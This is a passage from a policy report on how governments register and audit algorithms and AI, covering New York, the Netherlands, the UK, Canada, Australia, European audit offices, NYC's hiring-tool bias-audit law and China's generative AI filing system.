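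In August 2026, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli reported that the city had only partially implemented each of his three 2023 recommendations and that agencies were still not reporting their use of AI clearly, according to Smart Cities Dive. DiNapoli told City & State that the city still had no complete inventory (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026), and his auditors objected that it relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its latest list was the longest yet, which doesn't answer the objection. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to evaluate tools and take complaints from the public, which would give the city a source of information other than the agencies. The office was due by June 2026, but by September the city had budgeted for six positions and announced nothing about the office's work.

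A simple outside check found omissions in New York State's first AI inventory, published in December 2025. The inventory listed 19 programs from only 13 of roughly 100 agencies. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) compared it with contract records and other public sources. The motor vehicle department had declared a translation tool but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010. The state's homeland security division and the State Police both had contracts for Dataminr, a service that monitors for threats and has drawn criticism for surveilling protesters, but only the homeland security division had listed it.

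## How complete are government algorithm registers outside the United States?

Central government agencies in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia publish details of their algorithms because government policy requires it. No statute does, whereas the US federal and Californian inventories are required by statute. An agency that ignores the policy seldom breaks a law, so compliance depends on how much pressure ministers, auditors and members of parliament apply. A register may omit some systems or lack required information about those it lists. Outside checks have found many entries with missing information, but they have not produced a reliable estimate of the share of systems registered in any of the four countries.

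### The Dutch register

The Dutch government launched its Algorithm Register in 2022, partly because of a motion parliament passed after the childcare-benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The interior ministry told parliament that the register held 675 entries at the start of 2025 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). By June 5, 2026, the total was 1,450, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

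The entries fall into three categories. Category A is for high-risk AI systems as defined in the EU's AI Act. Category B is for "impactful" algorithms, which the Dutch defence ministry describes as those that have direct legal consequences for people or influence how the government deals with them. Category C is for any others that organisations choose to publish, such as software that finds personal data in documents so that staff can black it out. In June 2026 there were 41 entries in category A, 653 in B and 757 in C. More than half of the entries therefore fall outside the two categories that parliament has pressed ministries to register.

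The total isn't a count of distinct systems either. In February 2025, the municipalities of Wijchen and Druten had separate entries in the Algorithm Register for what appears to be the same chatbot, Robin.

The number of entries varies widely across local government. Amsterdam has 69, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43, while Maastricht and Zwolle have joined the register without publishing anything. Only two of the 25 regional public health services have an entry. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says that smaller organisations are often less transparent because they have little capacity to manage new technology as well as use it. But as with California's empty return, having no entries could also mean that an organisation has nothing to declare.

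### Why 5% is not a compliance rate

The most quoted figure about the Dutch register is that it included only 5% of the AI systems counted in an October 2024 audit. The audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, covers 70 central government organisations, which said they were using or had used 433 AI systems. About 22 of these were in the register.

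The 5% looks like a terrible compliance rate, but it isn't a compliance rate at all. Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments and organisations had already stopped using 141, which leaves about 125. About two-thirds of all the systems served mainly internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct impact on citizens or businesses. If the same proportion holds among the 125, only about 42 were in use and directly affected the public. The same 22 entries look very different depending on which systems they are compared with:

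| Compared with | Systems | Share in the register |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, past and present | 433 | 5% |
| All except those no longer in use | 292 | 8% |
| Systems in use | 125 | 18% |
| Systems in use that directly affect the public | about 42 | 52% |

The figures in the lower rows are upper limits, because they assume that all 22 registered systems belong to the smaller group. Even the figure in the last row is not a compliance rate, since a system can affect the public without being high-risk or impactful. Ministries had also promised to register their high-risk systems only by the end of 2025, more than a year after the audit.

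The audit gives better evidence on what the government knew about its own AI. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. For 35% of the systems in use, they didn't know whether the system was meeting expectations.

The audit also found an incentive to classify systems as minimal risk. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, explained that the government has to assess the risks itself, and that an organisation doesn't have to meet all the requirements if it labels a system minimal risk. Ministries' later answers are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. In 2025 the defence ministry said it knew of no high-risk systems, although some of its units had not finished looking. The education ministry also reported none. Both answers may be right, because many government algorithms are simple rules that the AI Act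 doesn't treat as AI.

### What Dutch auditors found in the entries

Members of parliament have repeatedly complained that ministries were filling the register too slowly, and asked the government to consider making registration a legal duty. In September 2025 the state secretary responsible, Eddie van Marum, declined "for now". He preferred to turn the government's Algorithm Framework, a collection of rules and advice on responsible use, into a standard that independent auditors could test public bodies against. Each body would then answer to its own council or board for the results. He also asked the central government's audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk (ADR), to test the quality and completeness of the register.

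The ADR's reports, published in October 2026, cast doubt on the plan to replace a legal duty with an auditable framework. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that six of the eight organisations in the ADR's first study had been largely unaware of the framework. Only three could largely show that their algorithm complied with EU data protection law.

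For its second study, the ADR examined 37 register entries from ten national organisations. The administrative fields were almost always in order, but most of the substantive fields did not follow the publication standard. In the field for weighing pros and cons, organisations listed almost only advantages. They left the field for impact assessments empty in two-thirds of the entries. An outsider could not follow a third of the descriptions.

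For example, an entry from early 2025 describes an algorithm that the tax authority uses to check whether employers correctly apply statements about the private use of company vans, which affect payroll tax. The tax authority listed the algorithm as impactful and in use, but under "impact assessment" the register showed "Field not filled in". Readers can learn from the entry that the government may be selecting some employers for closer attention, but not whether anyone has examined the consequences.

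The ADR's most important finding is that five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought. Two of them called this a blind spot. The omission is systematic, because an organisation without such a process may leave every algorithm it bought out of the register, even if it carefully describes the ones it built. It was also sometimes unclear whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it, so each could reasonably leave it to the other. Gemeente.nu, a news site for municipalities, points out that municipalities often use suppliers' software, so the gap could be larger there.

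### The United Kingdom

British departments fill in a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and the government publishes the completed records. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Government policy made it mandatory for departments in February 2024. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no department had yet registered a system under the new requirement.

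In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, reported that there were 33 records as of January. It criticised the slow progress and warned that poor transparency could damage public trust in the government's use of AI. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, 37% of the 87 public bodies that responded were using AI. These figures can't be combined to give a coverage rate, because the survey included internal tools that the standard leaves out, and the standard also covers algorithms that aren't AI.

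Departments published nothing for the first nine months of a mandatory rule, then published records within weeks of critical press coverage. In California, two departments similarly declared systems after reporters pointed out the omissions. In both places, public embarrassment seems to have prompted at least as much disclosure as the rule itself.

### Canada

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies. The register fulfils a government commitment to transparency. It is separate from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a 2019 administrative rule that requires departments to assess the likely impact of automated decision systems.

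In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries. They first counted basic characteristics, such as who uses each system, who supplied it and how far along it is, and searched the descriptions for recurring words and phrases. They then coded the text using a three-part framework covering the algorithm (including its data and how uncertain its results are), the organisation around it (including resources, training and law) and human discretion (the professional judgement of the people who use the system). The researchers recorded what the entries emphasised and what they left out.

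Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems in the register were for internal use, mainly to improve efficiency. The descriptions covered mostly technical capabilities, with little about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems require. They conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability", because it presents AI as a reliable tool rather than as decision-making that people can contest.

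Suppose a department uses a model to sort applications by risk. Its register entry might name the supplier and the data source but omit whether an employee may overrule the score, what training that employee had, and how often the score is wrong. A refused applicant would know that a model existed but not who was responsible for the refusal.

The study examines the register as a document and doesn't audit the systems, so an entry that doesn't mention training is not evidence that nobody was trained. It also can't reveal systems that departments left out of the register. The coding involved a good deal of judgement. One researcher did the first round and settled disagreements with three colleagues, but the team did not calculate how often independent coders would have agreed.

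The omissions are still credible, because they follow from the form. The fields the study describes cover a system's users, status, capabilities, data sources, results, developer and supplier, but not what a person has to do with the output. The government could fix much of this by adding a few questions, although the Dutch experience suggests organisations would often leave them blank.

### Australia

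Since February 2025, most Australian federal departments and agencies have had to publish an "AI transparency statement" on their websites, describing in general terms how they use and govern AI. The government doesn't ask them to publish a list of systems. They must also appoint an accountable official. The policy exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies, and only encourages government bodies with a separate corporate identity to comply.

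Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, tested whether a member of the public could find and use these statements. When they began in August 2025, they found no central collection of statements and no list of the agencies required to publish them. They took a list of federal bodies from the information commissioner's office, matched 198 of those bodies to official websites, and searched for statements automatically and by hand.

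The researchers collected 110 statements, some from bodies that had published voluntarily. The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, considered 92 bodies to be bound by it, all of them compliant. The researchers found another 30 bodies that might be covered but for which they could find no statement. Compliance is therefore between 75% (92 of 122), if the policy binds all 30, and 100%, if it binds none of them. The government could have removed this uncertainty by publishing a list of the bodies covered.

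Many of the statements were of little use. In 19 of them, agencies repeated or paraphrased the government's standard without adding anything substantive. In five, Weatherall and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agency used AI at all. Fourteen statements did not address human oversight, including seven from agencies that were using AI. In another 14, agencies said they used no AI, which the researchers did not try to verify.

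Agencies face no penalty for ignoring the policy, and Australian courts are reluctant to let people sue over breaches of policy rather than law. A stronger duty begins on December 10, 2026, when an amendment to privacy law will require many agencies to publish information about automated decision-making in their privacy policies.

New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, has internal AI registers. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that state auditors looked at the ten agencies with more significant AI use and found that all ten kept a register. But only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed in their registers. The other six had not made sure that their registers matched their assessments.

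An auditor can easily find this kind of gap by comparing an agency's register with the assessments in its own files, without searching contracts or court records for unknown systems. The auditors also reviewed 15 AI projects and found that agencies had assessed 13 of them under the state's AI framework. The other two predated the framework. Agencies also told the auditors that staff were using generative AI tools without authorisation, and some of that use would appear in neither the registers nor the assessments.

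The report on New South Wales also includes the kind of information that was scarce in the Canadian entries. For the state's seatbelt cameras, it explains that humans never see most of the images, and that at least three people review every potential offence before a fine is issued. A register could briefly give the same kind of information for every system that affects the public.

### Twelve European audit offices

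Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve national audit offices compared how prepared their governments were for AI. Israel's State Comptroller coordinated the work, and the other participants were Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Their report, *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), published by EUROSAI, the European association of audit offices, is based on more than 92 questions about subjects from budgets to staff.

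The audit spans many countries but doesn't measure what share of systems their registers include. It did not match registers against independent lists of systems, and not every office could answer every question. Its findings suggest why registers in many countries would be thin. All the governments had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines, and fewer than half could point to a clearly defined AI budget. Agencies did not consistently monitor their projects, and an agency that has never measured a system's error rate can't report it in a register, even if required to. Where agencies did measure results, they often concentrated on efficiency and paid less attention to service quality, model performance or risk.

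The audit offices recommend "consistent portfolio visibility" and minimum reporting standards, so that a government can see all its AI projects in one place and compare them.

### Who exposed the harmful systems?

It is hard to find a harmful government system that a register exposed first. The best-known Dutch cases came to light in other ways.

In the childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority chose which parents to check with a risk model that took account of whether a parent was a Dutch citizen. Parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought the accusations for years. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and from 2018 journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL uncovered much of the affair. The data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. The register didn't miss this case, because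 it didn't exist yet. Parliament wanted a register because of what parents, lawyers and journalists had found.

The student-grant case is a better test because it became public after the register opened. The education agency DUO gives larger grants to students who live away from their parents, and it used an algorithm to select students for fraud checks. The algorithm used each student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. In June 2023 the broadcaster NOS, the investigative platform Investico and the Higher Education Press Agency revealed that nearly all the accused students in the court cases they examined had a migration background. DUO stopped using the algorithm, and in March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination.

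A complete register entry probably wouldn't have exposed the problem by itself. The algorithm didn't use ethnicity or nationality, so an entry listing its inputs would have looked neutral. The journalists saw the pattern because they had information about the people DUO accused, which registers don't contain. An entry could still have helped, since a reader who knew that students got higher risk scores for living near their parents might have asked which groups tend to study close to home.

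A third case was still developing in December 2026. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), citing the newspaper de Volkskrant, reports that the Dutch benefits agency was still using an algorithm it had not registered. Since 2022 the agency has used the algorithm, called "Persoonlijk begeleiden" (personal guidance), to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and help them report changes in their income or living situation before they build up debts. More than 1,800 parents had accepted the offer of help by June 2024. The Court of Audit reported serious flaws in May 2025. Colleagues investigating abuse could read the notes made by staff who advised parents, so parents who accepted help might have been giving information to fraud investigators.

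Auditors found the flaws here and a newspaper publicised the missing entry, but the register made the omission easy to check, because anyone can look up whether an algorithm is listed. The agency may not have missed a deadline. In July 2026 the government told parliament that ministries and their agencies would register their risk-selection algorithms by the end of the year, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026).

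In 2022 the Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its requirements, Computable reported. The other six had problems ranging from poor monitoring to bias and the risk of data leaks. In November 2026 the data protection authority found that the tax authority failed 10 of 12 checks on data protection, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). Among other things, the tax authority was doing too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria and could not show that people were meaningfully involved in decisions.

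In Britain, The Guardian reported in December 2024 that an internal government assessment had found bias in a model used to detect fraud in claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The assessment became public because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had requested it under freedom of information law.

### Are registers supposed to find faults?

The people who run these registers could argue that detecting problems was never the main purpose. Van Marum described the Dutch register as aimed primarily at transparency towards citizens, although regulators, researchers and other public bodies increasingly use it too. Officials from the interior ministry and Amsterdam told Digital Government, a government website, that registration is only the starting point for a discussion about safeguards and risks. Canada's government also expected its register to help departments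 avoid duplicating one another's work.

A register can't be expected to do an auditor's work, but it can be useful without ever leading to a scandal. Citizens can learn from it that an algorithm exists, and a department may discover through it that nobody is responsible for one. It may also deter careless launches.

But the registers often fall short of these more modest aims too. A description that outsiders can't follow doesn't inform the public, and an organisation with no process for recording purchased algorithms isn't keeping proper track of the algorithms it uses. Part of the Dutch Algorithm Register's stated purpose is also to let citizens, organisations and the media check whether the government follows the law. To do that, they need to know a system's drawbacks and the results of any impact assessment, which are among the fields that organisations fill in worst.

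The Dutch government allows organisations to leave out details that fraudsters could exploit, such as the criteria a system uses to select people for fraud checks. Readers would need those same details to notice a discriminatory proxy. The public version of an entry could reasonably omit them if the data protection authority received and checked the full version. Without that check, the organisation that wants to keep its criteria secret also decides whether secrecy is necessary.

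## Did New York City's hiring-tool law find biased tools?

Government registers mostly require agencies to describe their systems. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, in force since July 2023, goes further by requiring employers to have certain hiring software tested for bias and to publish the results. The published tests contain many results that would justify a closer look at a tool. But few employers have published results, and the law doesn't require anyone to act on a bad one.

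### What the law requires

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool". This is software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates using machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) counts screening as an employment decision, so it covers a résumé filter as well as a tool that picks the final candidate.

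Employers and employment agencies have three main duties. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, and they must post a summary of the latest audit on their website. They must also tell candidates at least 10 business days in advance that they will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, puts the fine at $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, with each day of use counting as a separate violation.

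Local Law 144 doesn't forbid biased tools. An employer can publish an audit showing severe bias and keep using the tool, though it may be breaking anti-discrimination law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144 but not the ban on discrimination. It told auditors that it would refer discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### The impact ratio

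The central number in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool advances 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. The women's impact ratio is 30/50 = 0.6. The customary threshold is 0.8, from the "four-fifths rule" of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The EEOC generally treats a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, but calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.6 is a reason to ask whether the tool measures something the job requires, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

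### Why a missing audit proved nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell students to look for audits and notices as job seekers would. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, leading internship providers, and employers from their own earlier search for audits. They removed employers far from New York City and picked 391 of the remaining 511 at random. In autumn 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

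| | Employers | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Full sample | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Some accounts give 14 audits among 267 employers and others give 18 among 391, and both are correct. The group of 267 is the fairer test for notices because they usually accompany a job advertisement.

The sample leaned towards professional jobs, and the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. But the researchers also added employers from their earlier search for audits, which would tend to raise the audit count, so the real rate of publication among similar employers may have been even lower.

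The researchers did not accuse the other 373 employers of breaking the law. Some may not use such software, and others may not know about the law or may still be looking for an auditor. Some may have put the audit somewhere obscure, kept it private, or concluded that the law doesn't cover their tool. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

DCWP's rules make it easy for employers to reach that last conclusion. A tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. A tool whose score counts for 40% of a decision is outside the law if the interview counts for 45% and references for 15%, but it needs an audit if the interview counts for 35% and references for 25%. Applicants can't see these weights, so they can't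 tell whether the law covers the tool. The federal "principal basis" test gives agencies a similar way to exclude tools, and New York City also lets its agencies decide which of their own tools to report.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, to comply with the law. The law therefore changed how that employer hired, but a count of audits would not show this. It is unclear whether the change helped applicants, because the human reviewers may have been more biased than the tool.

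### What 116 audits showed

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. These results count as catches because the public would probably not have seen the figures without the law. But nobody has established which of these disparities amount to discrimination.

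The 53% figure also makes the typical result look more unequal than it was. Each audit contains ratios for many groups, including combinations such as Asian women, and a single low ratio puts the audit in the 53%. In the smaller set of reports behind *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Small groups can also have low ratios by chance. If a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of group, it will select nine or fewer members of a 25-person group about 11% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.72 or less.

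Missing data, on the other hand, can hide a disparity. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming, for each group in turn, that all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

lowest possible selection rate = selected / (applied + unknown)

highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown)

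If a tool selects 45 of a group's 100 known applicants and 50% of the leading group, the group's impact ratio is 0.9. If another 50 applicants are of unknown race, the group's selection rate could be as low as 45/150 (30%) or as high as 95/150 (63%), so its impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27.

On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the people who don't state their race are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that applicants with unknown demographics had the same mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

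### Why the audits were hard to use

The search took hundreds of hours because the city doesn't collect the audits in one place. Employers posted them on careers pages, in privacy policies and in individual job descriptions. Some replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the old results disappeared.

Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. In 86%, they could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose that date.

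A reader often can't tell whether an audit describes hiring at the employer that posted it. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit may contain little or no data from that employer. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some underlying results.

If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. In some audits, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Random scores tend to show equal treatment of every group, whatever the tool does in practice.

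For tools that give scores, the rules define the selection rate as the share of a group that scores above the median. Employers set their own cutoffs, which may be much higher, so an audit could follow the rules and still miss a disparity among the applicants an employer selects. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 are from one group and 4 from the other, the ratio at the actual cutoff is 4/16 = 0.25.

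### Why an employer might hide a bad audit

The published audits can't show what share of hiring tools is biased, because employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for not publishing. *Null Compliance* calculates that fine as at most $547,500 a year. An employer that doesn't publish also has a good chance of avoiding the fine, since outsiders can't tell whether it needed an audit.

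Suppose 100 employers each use a tool that the law covers, and 40 of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 30% of the employers with good results publish them, but only 10% of those with bad results do, the public will see 18 good audits and four bad ones. About 18% of the published audits will show a ratio below 0.8, compared with 40% of all the tools.

There is some evidence that employers hold back audits with low ratios. In interviews for a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. People in the industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. The researchers learned of one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. But many employers published low ratios, and nobody has measured how many withheld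 them.

The incentives may have shifted since then. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under the previous administration, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against "disparate impact". That protection can make a hiring practice illegal if it shuts out one group without good reason. Employers probably have less to fear from federal enforcement now, but the protection is still in the Civil Rights Act, so a published audit could help an applicant who sues.

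### How the city checked

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. Applicants can complain that an employer gave no notice of a tool, but without that notice they may never learn that the employer used one. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told the City Council that DCWP had not received many complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". She also said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to make up for that lack of expertise.

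In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. His staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, to complain about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced the HireVue audits with the overlapping results.

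DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits, which it found through the work of Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

None of the 17 possible breaches has been proved. Still, DCWP's count is hard to trust, because the agency had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review could find an employer that should have published one and didn't.

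DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because an agency that waits for complaints and doesn't receive most of them would see little non-compliance even if it were common.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and monitor whether employers renew them each year. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had flagged. *Null Compliance* had interpreted the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it.

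Since January 2026, DCWP has had a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to identify their automated hiring tools now. However, no penalty or rule change under Local Law 144 in 2026 has come to light. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) surveys Levine's early enforcement actions and includes none under this law. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

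Connecticut drew on New York City's law for its own hiring-tool rules, which take effect in October 2027. Employers there will have to tell applicants about a tool's purpose and the data it uses, but won't have to commission a bias audit (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

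## What has China's algorithm registry caught?

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), tests public chatbots with questions before they launch and searches for services whose providers never filed, whereas New York City lets employers decide whether its hiring-tool law covers them and then mostly waits for complaints. Outsiders can see little of what the CAC's checks achieve.

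### Three procedures

The name "algorithm registry" covers three procedures, some much more demanding than others. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, worked out much of how they operate from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

The duty to file algorithms began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose what people see in a feed. Within ten working days of launching a service, the provider must submit its name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the information it proposes to make public. In late 2022 the government extended the duty to "deep synthesis", which largely overlaps with generative AI. The same model may need two filings. Baidu, for example, filed ERNIE once for its consumer app and website and again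 for the products it sells to businesses. Several sources told Bit Wise that the algorithm filing is relatively easy and largely a formality.

Generative AI services for the public face a stricter filing under the Interim Measures, rules that took effect in August 2023. The text of the Interim Measures only repeats the earlier filing duty, but the CAC created a second procedure alongside the old one. The provider submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. If officials are not satisfied with the model's behaviour, the provider fine-tunes it and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Some lawyers said the CAC outsources the testing to other agencies.

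Local registration, which the CAC's local offices handle, is for applications that call a model someone else has already filed, usually through an API (a connection that lets one company's software use another company's model). Zhu and Lü (2026) explain in *企业AI备案了吗？*, a lawyers' guide for companies, that the office relies on the model's own filing and mainly asks who runs the new application, which model it calls, what it offers and how the operator will keep it safe.

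All three procedures apply to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", meaning services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. China has separate reporting rules for program trading.

### Registration or licence?

Two leading scholars of China's AI policy disagree about whether the system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that, according to lawyers, many AI firms were "merely required to register their security assessment filings" with local CAC offices and didn't need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators treated the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. The difference matters because only a licensing system lets the government decide which models go online.

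The disagreement between Sheehan and Zhang depends on whether a company can launch before the authority has accepted its filing. It can under the algorithm filing rules, because the filing deadline falls after the launch. For public chatbots, the evidence that Bit Wise collected supports Sheehan's description. Officials get access before launch and can ask for changes, and the service stays offline until they accept it. Zhang's description better fits the wording of the Interim Measures and the applications that need only a local registration.

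This evidence has weaknesses. The lawyers contradicted one another on whether companies start the stricter filing themselves or wait for the CAC to ask, and on whether provincial offices test models or just forward the documents. The interviews are more than two years old, and the process may have changed since. One lawyer said the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs. The CAC had accepted 190 models by then, and the total has since grown more than sixfold, so officials may now spend less time on each one.

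Even so, the tests are a form of verification, because officials can choose what to ask, although the company supplies the test account. Dutch ministries and Californian agencies describe their own systems, and nobody who receives those descriptions tests the systems.

### What the tests look for

The CAC doesn't publish its tests, so the best guide is the national standard behind them. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an early version by the national cybersecurity standards committee, combines requirements that are common internationally with others that its translators considered specific to China's tightly censored internet, such as guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. It also requires a security assessment of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software. A later standard, translated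 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation. This later standard applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so political influence is the reason for the tests, even if they also cover other things.

The insiders Bit Wise spoke to all agreed that content security would be "front and center", and the Interim Measures require chatbots' output to represent "core socialist values". The paperwork is consistent with this focus on content. A list of blocked keywords helps an official judge what a chatbot will refuse to discuss, but it is of little use for judging whether the model could help someone break into a computer network. A tester would have to give the model hacking tasks to find that out.

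The regulator pays some attention to dangerous uses. In its July 2026 summary of a clean-up campaign, it praised the developer MiniMax for blocking people who tried to write viruses and phishing software. But MiniMax was policing its users after launch, which is different from a test that a model had to pass. The filing tests, as far as is known, seem to focus mostly on political and other unwanted content. Nobody outside the process can say what percentage of the testing that makes up, or whether officials have ever held back a model because of its capabilities.

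The CAC can already keep a chatbot offline over its answers about history, so it could also add tests for hacking or weapons without a new licensing law.

### How many services have filed

By the end of 2024, providers had filed 302 generative AI services and registered 105 applications (MLex, *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024*, 2025). A year later the totals were 748 and 435 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). Since then the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has announced a new batch every two months. Digital Policy Alert recorded the batches for January and February (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and for March and April. The number of filed services reached 988 by June 30 (Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026),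 and providers filed another 124 in July and August (Yicai, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026). The latest batch covers September and October (CAC, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

| Period | Services filed | Total filed | Applications registered | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
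| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

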